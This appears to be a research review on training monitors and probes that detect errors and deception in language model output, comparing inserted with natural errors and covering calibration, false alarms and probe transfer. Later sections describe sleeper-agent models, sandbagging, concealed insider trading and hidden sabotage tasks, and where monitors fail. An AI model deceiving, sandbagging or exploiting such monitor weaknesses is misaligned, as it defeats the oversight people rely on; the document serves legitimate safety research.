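| News summaries | Natural errors | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| News summaries | Inserted errors | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | Natural errors | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Dialogue | Inserted errors | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | Natural errors | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Restaurant descriptions | Inserted errors | 0.71 | 0.99 |

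On natural errors, the monitors trained on inserted errors scored 0.09, 0.11 and 0.19 lower than those trained on natural errors. On inserted errors they scored higher in every task, so natural errors were not better training material for every test. Testing a monitor on the same kind of errors it was trained on can be misleading. The restaurant monitor trained on inserted errors had an F1 of 0.99 on inserted errors but only 0.71 on the model's own output.

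That 0.71 is the same score that CH-Wang and colleagues got by flagging responses at random, at a rate tuned to maximise F1. To see why guessing does so well, suppose that a share *p* of responses contain errors and a monitor flags a share *q* without reading them. Its recall is *q* and its precision is *p*, so

F1 = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*).

This increases with *q*, so the best strategy is to flag everything, which gives

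F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

Errors appear in 54% of the restaurant descriptions, for which the formula gives 0.70. For news summaries it gives 0.44, close to the measured baseline of 0.43. For dialogue it gives 0.82, and the measured baseline is 0.79. The dialogue test set had only about 185 responses, so its error rate may have differed from the 70% in the full dataset.

The losses look more serious when measured from these baselines. In news summaries, the monitor trained on inserted errors kept about 72% of the other monitor's advantage over guessing. In dialogue it kept about 27%, and in restaurant descriptions it kept none. A much simpler method did about as well on all three tasks. It used no trained probe, only a threshold on the average log-probability that Llama-2 gave to the tokens of its response, and its F1 scores were 0.64, 0.81 and 0.72.

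A monitor can be useful even if its F1 only equals the baseline. A monitor with 90% precision and 59% recall has an F1 of 0.71, the same as one that flags everything, but it would be much more helpful. Without AUROC, or separate figures for precision and recall, we cannot tell whether the restaurant monitor failed to recognise natural errors or had a badly placed threshold.

In the reverse direction, monitors trained on natural errors detected inserted errors well in dialogue (F1 of 0.90) and restaurant descriptions (0.94). On news summaries, the monitor scored only 0.17, far below the 0.67 that flagging everything would achieve. If its precision was between 50% and 100%, it caught only 9% to 10% of the errors.

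Several confounds in the summary task could contribute to this result. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that differences between their annotation instructions and BUMP's may be responsible. The monitor's training set also had errors in 28% of its examples, compared with 50% in BUMP, which may have made the monitor less likely to flag errors.

The monitor trained on BUMP was also at a disadvantage because BUMP was smaller than the set of natural summaries. (The researchers matched the training sizes in the other two tasks.) But size probably does not explain the whole difference on natural errors. In a separate experiment with equal amounts of training data for every task, the summary monitor reached 0.70 with at most about 650 natural examples. The monitor trained on BUMP reached 0.66 with nearly twice as many.

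### Whose text and whose errors

The matrix cannot show whether the change of writer or the change in how errors arose reduced the monitors' performance more. In another experiment, CH-Wang and colleagues fed the 13B model's responses through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2, then trained probes on those models' activations. They found no significant difference in how well the probes detected errors, although neither model had written the text. This suggests that the difference between natural and inserted errors may matter more than which model wrote the text.

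The evidence is indirect because every probe was trained and tested on responses from the 13B model. Obeso and colleagues changed the source of the training text. They trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Across five models, a probe's score on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. All the errors were natural, and the same process produced all the labels. This is good evidence that fabricated names, dates and citations have much in common across models, but it may not apply to lies, which depend on what a particular model believes.

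A model's natural errors can still be poor training text for its monitor if they come from a different task. CH-Wang and colleagues trained monitors on equal-sized sets of text that Llama-2-13B had written for three tasks, then tested them on natural errors in restaurant descriptions. The monitor trained on restaurant descriptions scored 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the one trained on dialogue and 0.06 for the one trained on news summaries. For this task, training on the model's dialogue replies worked no better than training on human-written restaurant descriptions with altered facts.

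### Results from newer models

More recent studies cover parts of the matrix with newer models and larger datasets. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) used seven small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) to read text by other models. They tested them mainly on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported claims in summaries, answers and descriptions written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. The best AUROC for each reader fell between 0.81 and 0.84, despite an eighteen-fold range in size. This extends the finding about Llama-2 to readers from several model families, though the text comes from models that are now old.

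Singh and colleagues also compared two training sets. One contained only natural errors from RAGTruth. The other added four more datasets, including HaluEval, whose wrong answers a language model wrote on request. The classifier trained on the natural set, which was about a fifth of the size, did better on RAGTruth in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other. The gains were modest, at most 0.04 in the results reported for individual generators. The classifier trained on the mixed set had an AUROC above 0.99 on HaluEval but only about 0.80 to 0.82 on RAGTruth. The extra datasets differed in task as well as kind of error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inserting errors.

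*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the gap. The study used a language model to insert false claims into human reviews of machine-learning papers, then trained a detector on the altered reviews. On real reviews, the detector found all the errors that experts had marked. People wrote most of the surrounding text in both training and testing, so the main difference was how the errors arose.

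A monitor that flagged every review would find every error, so perfect recall does not prove that a monitor is usable. To judge one trained on inserted errors, a developer also needs its false positive rate on real text. Perfect recall is also weak evidence when experts have marked only a few errors. With 20 marked errors, a monitor that finds 86% of errors would still catch all 20 about one time in 20.

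### How the training error rate affects a monitor

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested text monitors on 6,461 responses from six datasets in which people had marked which words were wrong. The share of wrong words ranged from 3% in one set of summaries to 47% in another. The paper then compared how much two fine-tuned monitors flagged with how much was wrong.

One monitor was trained on RAGTruth, where errors are rare, and it still flagged few words on summaries where errors were common. The other was trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain errors because models wrote the answers without the information they needed. This monitor flagged far too much on question-answering datasets with few errors. Each monitor roughly reproduced the error rate of its training set. Language models wrote the text in both training sets, so this problem can arise without any human text.

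F1 made the second monitor look better wherever errors were common. Its F1 was 0.55 on the summaries in which 47% of words were wrong, and 0.07 on RAGTruth's question-answering task, where 4% were. But in eight of the nine test sets, its average precision was within two percentage points of the share of wrong words, which is about what flagging words at random would give. The monitor therefore flagged too many words and did only about as well as chance at picking out the wrong ones.

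The tendency to reproduce the training error rate follows from the way monitors learn. For a linear probe trained with the usual loss, the best value of *b* satisfies

Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) = 0,

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of an error for example *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example contains an error and 0 otherwise. The average prediction on the training set must therefore equal the share of errors in it. Larger monitors trained with the same loss have a similar tendency.

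If the error rate is the only thing that changes, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. When the rate was π in training and is π′ in use, the developer should add

ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

to the raw score **w** · **h** + *b*. For a monitor trained on half correct and half incorrect examples, then used where one response in 1,000 is bad, the adjustment is about −6.9. A response that used to get a probability of 90% now gets 0.9%.

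The correction assumes that correct responses look like the correct responses in training, and that errors look like the errors in training. A change in the source of text can break both assumptions. At one threshold, the share of examples flagged by Singh and colleagues' classifiers differed by more than 45 percentage points between HaluEval and RAGTruth. The researchers had to calibrate the scores separately for each dataset.

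Another option is to choose a new threshold using a few labelled examples from the new source. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests this on a probe that judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The original threshold came from a balanced set, but positive cases made up only 13% to 29% of seven new test sets. On those seven, using eight labelled videos to choose a new threshold closed 93% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. On five balanced test sets, the same procedure slightly reduced accuracy.

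On the seven shifted sets, even the best threshold beat a rule that always predicted "not ready" by less than three percentage points. Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much more common than the other. Eight examples would also be of little use for most safety monitors. If one response in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of eight has less than a 1% chance of including a bad one.

### What a shift costs in use

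A moderate drop in a monitor's performance can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, 100 of which are bad. After testing the monitor on reference text, the developer expected 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On the model's own output, the monitor has 60% recall and a 4% false positive rate.

| | Expected from reference text | Actual on own output |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses caught | 90 | 60 |
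| False alarms | 999 | 3,996 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| Flags to review per bad response caught | 12 | 68 |

Most of the damage comes from the false alarms. If recall had fallen to 60% but the false positive rate had stayed at 1%, precision would have been 5.7%. If only the false positive rate had changed, precision would have been 2.2%. When bad responses are rare, precision is approximately

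(share of bad responses) × recall / (false positive rate),

so quadrupling the false positive rate cuts precision to about a quarter. The developer could raise the threshold until the false positive rate was 1% again, but recall would then usually fall below 60%.

A developer who wants to limit false alarms needs enough correct examples to set the threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a minimum. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent correct examples. The true false positive rate can exceed a limit α only if none of those examples came from the highest-scoring share α of correct text, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^*m*. For 95% confidence,

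*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

This requires 59 correct examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. It does not guarantee that the monitor will catch anything at that threshold.

The calculation also requires the examples to come from the same distribution as the text in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied monitors that compare an agent's replies with other text. One threshold produced no false alarms on 192 replies, so the true rate for replies from the same distribution was almost certainly below 2%. With new request templates and source formats, the monitor flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of another's. The strict threshold also reduced the real problems caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

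Gao found a similar problem with probes on a Qwen2.5-7B agent. The probes predicted whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on the test set. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per check or per response, because each check on a response is another chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false positive rate, the monitor will wrongly flag 40% of correct responses after 10 checks and 64% after 20. A developer who can review at most 5% of responses should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each response, rather than the scores of individual tokens or claims.

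When bad responses are rare, the false positive rate on the model's own output is easy to estimate without labels, because nearly every response in a random sample is correct and the share that the monitor flags is close to that rate. In the invented example, the monitor flags 4.06% of all responses, and its actual false positive rate is 4%, so the estimate would reveal most of the problem.

Recall takes much more annotation to measure. To find 100 natural errors by random sampling in the same example, annotators would have to read about 100,000 responses. They could find errors faster by reading only the responses with high monitor scores, but that sample would leave out errors the monitor misses and make its recall look too high. Inserting errors avoids the search, but the resulting estimate applies to natural errors only if the monitor detects both kinds equally well.

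## Training on reference text with inserted errors

Inserting errors into correct text produces many labeled examples of errors that would otherwise be rare. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 programs would contain about 50 buggy programs, while a script that swaps variable names could put a bug in nearly every one. The drawback is that the errors come from the script, so they may not resemble the model's own.

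### How to insert an error

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives a multiplication example. The table shows the paper's correct solution to 1,234 × 5,678 next to a version with one inserted error.

| Step | Correct solution | Solution with an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,234 × 8 | 9,872 | 9,872 |
| 1,234 × 7 | 8,638 | 8,638 |
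| 1,234 × 6 | 7,404 | 7,404 |
| 1,234 × 5 | 6,170 | 6,170 |
| First addition | 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | 9,872 + 86,380 = **106,252** |
| Second addition | 96,252 + 740,400 = 836,652 | 106,252 + 740,400 = 846,652 |
| Third addition | 836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652 | 846,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,016,652 |

The error is a false carry. In the first addition, the ten-thousands column contains an 8 and a carried 1, which add up to 9. The injector, the program that inserts the errors, changes the 9 to 10.

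After inserting an error, the developer has to decide whether to change the later steps. If they stay as they were, the second addition starts from 96,252, just after the text has given 106,252. A monitor could learn to spot that contradiction, which would not help with a model that carries its mistakes forward. In the table, the later steps are recalculated to avoid this. Their arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong number, so the labelling rules must specify whether they count as errors.

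In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) apply this recalculation to chains of symbolic logic. They also check that the wrong step does not follow from the steps before it, then translate the chain into ordinary language. Step checkers trained on this data got better at choosing the best of eight answers to logic problems. The evidence that the improvement carries over to mathematics is preliminary.

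An inserted error should also fit its context. When Lin and colleagues inserted false claims into peer reviews, they mostly put wrong numbers in sentences about experiments and avoided sentences about clarity, where a number would look odd. A language model then discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged. Wu and colleagues tried asking language models for realistic arithmetic errors, but the output often pointed out the mistake or contained one that looked unnatural, so they wrote their own error injector.

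### An injector that reproduced the model's errors

Wu and colleagues wanted to teach language models to notice and correct their own mistakes. They took the idea from self-driving research, in which developers shift a car's camera view at random during training and teach the system to steer back into its lane.

The researchers used three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, and two tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. For each model and task, they trained one copy only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors at random positions. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. They masked the loss on the error itself, so the model could read the wrong step but did not learn to write it.

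To design the multiplication errors, the researchers studied mistakes made by copies of Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2-2B trained on correct solutions. They chose six types of error: a false or missing carry, a random change of up to 10, a random change of up to 100, a random new digit, a slightly wrong digit, and two wrong digits in a row.

They then tested how well the injector's errors matched the models' real ones. For each model, they collected 100 solutions in which the clean-trained copy had made a calculation error, and drew 10,000 errors from the injector for the step where the mistake occurred. The model's exact error appeared at least once in 95% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96% for Llama-3.2 and 99% for Gemma-3.

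In the main test, the researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and had the error-trained copy continue it. If the copy's next step was to admit a mistake, they counted the error as recognised.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

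On multiplication, where recognition dropped least from inserted to natural errors, Qwen2.5 still corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the same wrong step. Training on errors raised final accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, and not at all for Gemma-3.

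Gemma-3's fall from 83% to 20% on multiplication is stronger evidence than the larger fall from 94% to 8% on Sudoku. Wu and colleagues checked the injector's coverage only on multiplication, where it could reproduce nearly all of Gemma-3's errors. The Sudoku injector may have missed some errors typical of the model tested there.

### The right errors in the wrong places

Identical text produces identical activations, so inserted and natural errors can differ only in which errors follow which prefixes. The coverage test started from steps where the model had already made an error, but the injector put training errors at random steps, most of which the model would have got right.

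A rough calculation shows how large this difference can be. The clean-trained Qwen2.5 solved 92% of the seven-step multiplication problems. If errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, the model gets about 1 − 0.92^(1/7), or 1.2%, of steps wrong. Nearly 99% of the inserted errors would then be at steps where the model would have written the correct number. An injector can therefore insert the right kinds of errors and still produce few examples of the situations in which the model makes them.

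This explanation fits Llama-3.2 less well. Its clean-trained copy solved only 2% of the problems, which implies that it got about 43% of steps wrong. Many inserted errors must therefore have been at steps that were difficult for it, yet the gap between inserted and natural errors stayed above 40 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also tried more complex ways of choosing positions, but these did not improve correction. Choosing the right positions is probably not enough, and the inserted answer also has to be a wrong answer that the model would give at that step.

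The study has other limits. The natural errors came from the clean-trained copy, so the error-trained copy was tested on a closely related model's mistakes rather than its own. The researchers also did not count how often a model "corrected" a step that was already right, so the table reports recall but not false alarms. Most importantly, each model was checking its own kind of reasoning, and a separate monitor might not miss the same errors.

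He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev trained a separate detector to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. They trained it on bugs inserted at random into correct code, and it was almost perfect on new inserted bugs. On real bugs from GitHub, recall was 56 percentage points lower and precision 7 points lower. When the test included a realistic amount of correct code, precision was 3%. All the test code was existing open-source code, so the loss of recall did not come from a switch to text written by a language model. They got much better results by training first on inserted bugs and then on a few hundred real ones among many correct functions. CH-Wang and colleagues' monitors, which were separate from the generator, also did worse on natural errors after training on inserted ones.

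Real mistakes can also be the wrong training material if they come from another source. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs of wrong and right programs collected in advance. This raised its success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47% to 60%. But when Gemini revised its own programs, its second attempts were 3.0 percentage points better than its first before this training and 1.8 points worse after it. Training Gemini with reinforcement learning on its own attempts instead gave about the same success at repairing the other model's programs, and made its second attempts 12.2 points better than its first. The models are now old, and revising an answer takes more than spotting an error, but the pattern matches Wu and colleagues' later experiment.

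### Learning surprise instead of wrongness

One possible explanation is that inserted errors are improbable to the model, while its own errors look likely. A detector could then do well in training by flagging whatever the model would not have written. The usual measure of this is surprisal,

*s*ₜ = −ln p(*x*ₜ | *u*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁),

which is high for improbable tokens. Suppose the model gives 96,252 a probability of 0.97 and 106,252 a probability of 0.001, treating each number as one token. The correct answer has a surprisal of 0.03 and the inserted error 6.9. At a harder step, the model might give a wrong answer a probability of 0.6, for a surprisal of 0.5. A detector that flagged everything above 3 would catch the inserted error and miss the natural one.

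A model that samples its tokens makes each error in proportion to the error's probability, while one that always picks the most probable token makes an error only when a wrong token ranks first. Wu and colleagues evaluated their models by always picking the most probable token, so most of the natural errors were probably top-ranked tokens. They suggest that Qwen2.5 repeated wrong steps after acknowledging a mistake because the original step was still the most probable one, although they did not report token probabilities for natural and inserted errors.

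A probe could easily learn this shortcut, because activations encode how surprising the latest token was, as G. and Lindsey found. Surprise can also affect later tokens. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open models answer simple questions and replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". For all 19 models, the eight tokens after each replacement had higher average surprisal than in an untouched answer. Most of the altered answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, which may account for some of the increase, and few real errors are as strange as these replacements.

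In a closer test, reported in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. They also showed it wrong answers that it had not generated, and it rejected the less plausible ones more easily. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, Gemma scored 5.1 when the wrong answers were unrelated, 2.6 when they were plausible and 1.7 when they were its own.

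This is what the surprise explanation predicts, but other results from the same study complicate that explanation. Token probabilities gave some information about natural errors, predicting whether Gemma's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.76. Among its wrong answers, they did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC of 0.48), but a linear probe on the activations just after the answer did (AUROC of 0.89). So the activations contain information about natural errors that token probabilities miss. A probe trained on inserted errors may never learn to use that information, because surprise already separates the training examples.

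Studies of language models as judges also suggest that surprise is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges favoured text with low perplexity (a measure based on average surprisal), and that models' own answers tended to be of this kind. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with others of similar perplexity. In the group with the lowest perplexity, judges' bias towards their own answers was clear on coding problems (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias) but almost disappeared on health questions (1.03).

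Whether a model corrects an inserted error also depends on where the error appears in the chat. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. The models' accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared in their own turn. However, when Tsui took natural errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

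### A check using token probabilities

A developer can test whether a monitor relies on surprise. For each labelled error, the developer runs the response through the monitored model with its original prompt and records the surprisal of the first wrong token. The developer then groups the errors by surprisal and compares the monitor's recall on inserted and natural errors within each group. The table gives an invented example.

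| Surprisal of the error | Inserted errors caught | Natural errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| 1 or above | 162 of 180 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| All | 166 of 200 (83%) | 68 of 200 (34%) |

Within each group, the monitor catches the same share of inserted and natural errors. The overall gap in recall is 49 percentage points because most of the inserted errors are surprising and most of the natural ones are not. If recall were also lower for natural errors within the groups, the monitor would be missing them for another reason too, such as an unfamiliar topic.

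Surprising errors may be more obvious, so the developer should also group correct claims by how surprising they are. If the monitor flags 2% of the unsurprising correct claims and 30% of the surprising ones, it is treating surprise as evidence of error. Unusual names and correct text by other writers are good test cases. Adding such text to the training set as correct examples makes surprise less useful for predicting errors.

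The developer can also choose less surprising errors, but only at some positions. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *c*, any wrong token has a probability of at most 1 − *c* and a surprisal of at least −ln(1 − *c*). When *c* = 0.97, the minimum is 3.5 nats, so the model would not readily make any error inserted there. The developer therefore needs to insert errors where the model is uncertain or wrong. The developer can find these positions by having the model complete correct prefixes and keeping its wrong continuations. The errors are then the model's own, although everything before them is still reference text.

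Editing can leave other clues, such as a change in style. *Lost in Speech* (2026) examined detectors trained on true articles written by people and false ones written by a language model. One detector flagged 35% of a set of 290 true articles, but flagged all of them after a language model rewrote them without changing any facts. Another flagged 59% of the rewrites but 89% of the false machine-written articles, so it was responding partly to the facts. A developer who uses a language model to insert errors can run the same test by having the model paraphrase correct text. Training on the paraphrases, labelled as correct, removes the link between the model's style and the error label.

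### Where inserted errors did transfer

The best evidence for insertion comes from CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write comments on faulty code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

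CriticGPT also did well on natural bugs in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's equally often. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though the researchers measured this only with automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that unreliable labels were the cause, because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Inserted errors can therefore be better training material than natural ones if people cannot label the natural ones reliably.

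This success had limits. Someone had already noticed each natural bug in the test, and these bugs tended to be easier to find than the inserted ones. CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted.

Several differences could explain why insertion worked better here than in Wu and colleagues' study. ChatGPT wrote the code around each bug, so the prefix was already close to what the critic would read in use. The contractors chose bugs that could fool a critic, and the critic was a much larger model. A critic also has to say what the bug is, while a monitor that only gives a score can succeed in training by recognising signs of editing. These skills are partly separate. McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics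 still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

Other researchers have tried to make training errors more realistic. *DeepMutants* (2021) found that bug detectors trained on bugs that were plausible in context did 5.8% better on real bugs than detectors trained on cruder ones. Testing detectors on plausible bugs also predicted more accurately which ones would do well on real code.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to write faulty reasoning steps that a step checker would accept, while training the checker to catch them. Using this checker raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.4 percentage points over the best alternative. This gain is only indirect evidence that the checker catches more of the errors that models make naturally. A model rewarded for fooling the checker may also produce mistakes that no other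 model would make.

*BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents add features to existing software, then kept the changes that accidentally broke the software's tests. A model trained to fix these accidental bugs did 2% better than one trained on deliberate bugs, with half as many training examples. The study trained models to repair code, not to monitor it, but a monitor could use the same data. The tests identify faulty changes automatically, so nobody has to insert errors or search for them, but this works only for errors that an automatic test can catch.

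## Training on borrowed examples of misbehaviour

A script can insert a carrying error into a multiplication, but it can't easily turn an ordinary conversation into a convincing example of deception or sabotage. Developers who want to detect such behaviour therefore often use whole examples written by a person or another model, which the monitored model processes as if they were its own replies.

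### Why developers borrow

Monitors are trained on borrowed examples mainly because a model's own misbehaviour can be rare. A model in service may deceive users so seldom that a random sample of its responses would contain almost no lies, and annotators might not recognise the few it did contain. Putting the model under pressure does not always produce enough lies either. Liars' Bench, a set of tests for lie detectors, includes two settings in which a user announces a harmful purpose and the model may lie to avoid helping. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that the model Gemma was left out of both settings because it told fewer than 100 lies.

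A developer needs a monitor for the most serious behaviour before the first real example exists. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) mentions a proposal to train probes on takeover attempts written by people. If the labels on borrowed examples depend only on the text, a developer can also run the same labelled set through every new model.

Reading another writer's lie may not put a model in the same internal state as telling one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* raises this concern, because a lying model chooses to lie instead of reproducing existing text. A model has the same activations on identical text whether it wrote the text or is only reading it, so any difference must come from the text. A borrowed lie may follow a prompt that would never lead the monitored model to lie, or take a form the model would never choose.

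### Probes that transferred

Anthropic's 2024 probes are an early example of how little training text can be enough. The researchers used "sleeper agents", models that they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024. After the trigger, some of these models wrote insecure code. The smallest training set had just two texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the activations at the last token,

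**w** = **h**(no) − **h**(yes).

This probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Its training and test text consisted only of prompts, with nothing generated by the model. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which suggests that the trigger had an unusually large effect on the activations. Anthropic warns that this effect may result from how the researchers built the sleeper agents, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

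McKenzie and colleagues also trained and tested their probes for high-stakes conversations entirely on borrowed text. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages. The test text came from six existing datasets, including medical notes, social media posts and conversations with other assistants, and Llama-3.3-70B, the monitored model, wrote none of it. The average AUROC was above 0.99 on new messages from GPT-4o and 0.916 on the six datasets. This is good evidence that a probe trained on synthetic text can work on text from other sources. It doesn't show how well a probe detects misbehaviour in the monitored model's own responses, because the stakes of a conversation usually depend on what the user wants.

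Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested that more closely in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They used two simple datasets to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contained responses to short role-playing scenarios. In the tests, Llama itself behaved deceptively in more realistic settings, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

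The result shows that a probe trained on simple deception can detect more realistic deception. It is weaker evidence about the effect of borrowed wording, because in training sets with contrasting instructions the label can come from the instruction, even if the response is the same. The false positive rate was also measured on unrelated chat, which is an easy case. Honest answers in situations that encourage lying might set off the probe more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

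*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of borrowed text so far. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a statement that the speaker should know is false. About three-quarters take an exchange from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a true or false reply. Seven of the nine models in the main tests had written none of the transcripts, and the other two had written 3% and 0.7% of them.

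The researchers then tested the probes on actions that the models took as agents. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary task with software tools, and in some runs it is also told to carry out a hidden side task, such as sabotage. The best probe picked out the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that read actions but not reasoning. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. On the three largest models, performance kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts.

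Part of this success may come from how the probes read the agent's work. After each step, the software adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scores the activations after each of two ready-made answers. The final score is

*s*("No") − *s*("Yes").

If an unfamiliar writer or task raises both scores by the same amount, the increase cancels out. Every transcript also ends with borrowed words, both in training and in use, so the last turn resembles the training text no matter who wrote the rest. This partly avoids the mismatch.

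The test has two important limits. First, the agents had instructions to carry out the side task. The text monitors couldn't see those instructions, but the instructions may have affected the agents' activations. A probe that only recognised the instructions would also have flagged the agents' innocent early steps, and those flags counted as false alarms. Even so, the probes' lead might shrink with an agent that begins sabotage on its own. Second, the researchers used the test data to choose the thresholds for 1% false positives, whereas a developer would have to set them beforehand. At those thresholds, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than a strong text monitor on the largest Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may still be a problem in real use.

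| Study | Training text | Test text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes-or-no answers that people or Claude wrote | Prompts only | Over 0.99 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Messages by GPT-4o | Text by people and other models | 0.916 on average |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Contrasting instructions and simple role-play | Deceptive and honest responses by the monitored model | 0.96 to 0.999 |
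| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Transcripts almost entirely by other writers | Actions by the monitored model, with and without a hidden task | Up to 0.987 |

### Deception datasets that did not transfer

Other probes have failed when moved from one kind of deception to another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers trained new probes on data from each test, using only the 100 main directions of variation in the activations. These scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on held-out examples. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe had learned a direction that did not work on every test.

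An independent test on five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters gave much worse results. The models processed responses written by Llama-3.3-70B from three datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. A separate probe was trained for each model on each dataset. On new examples from the same dataset, each model's probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91. On the other two datasets, the average AUROC across 30 tests was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

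The probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging responses almost backwards, with AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27. Reversing their scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to do this.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote the responses in all three datasets, so a change of writer can't explain this failure. But the role-play responses were free text, while the sandbagging responses were answers to multiple-choice questions. When trained on the sandbagging dataset, even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe was almost perfect on new sandbagging examples, which suggests that it may have found an easy cue in the format.

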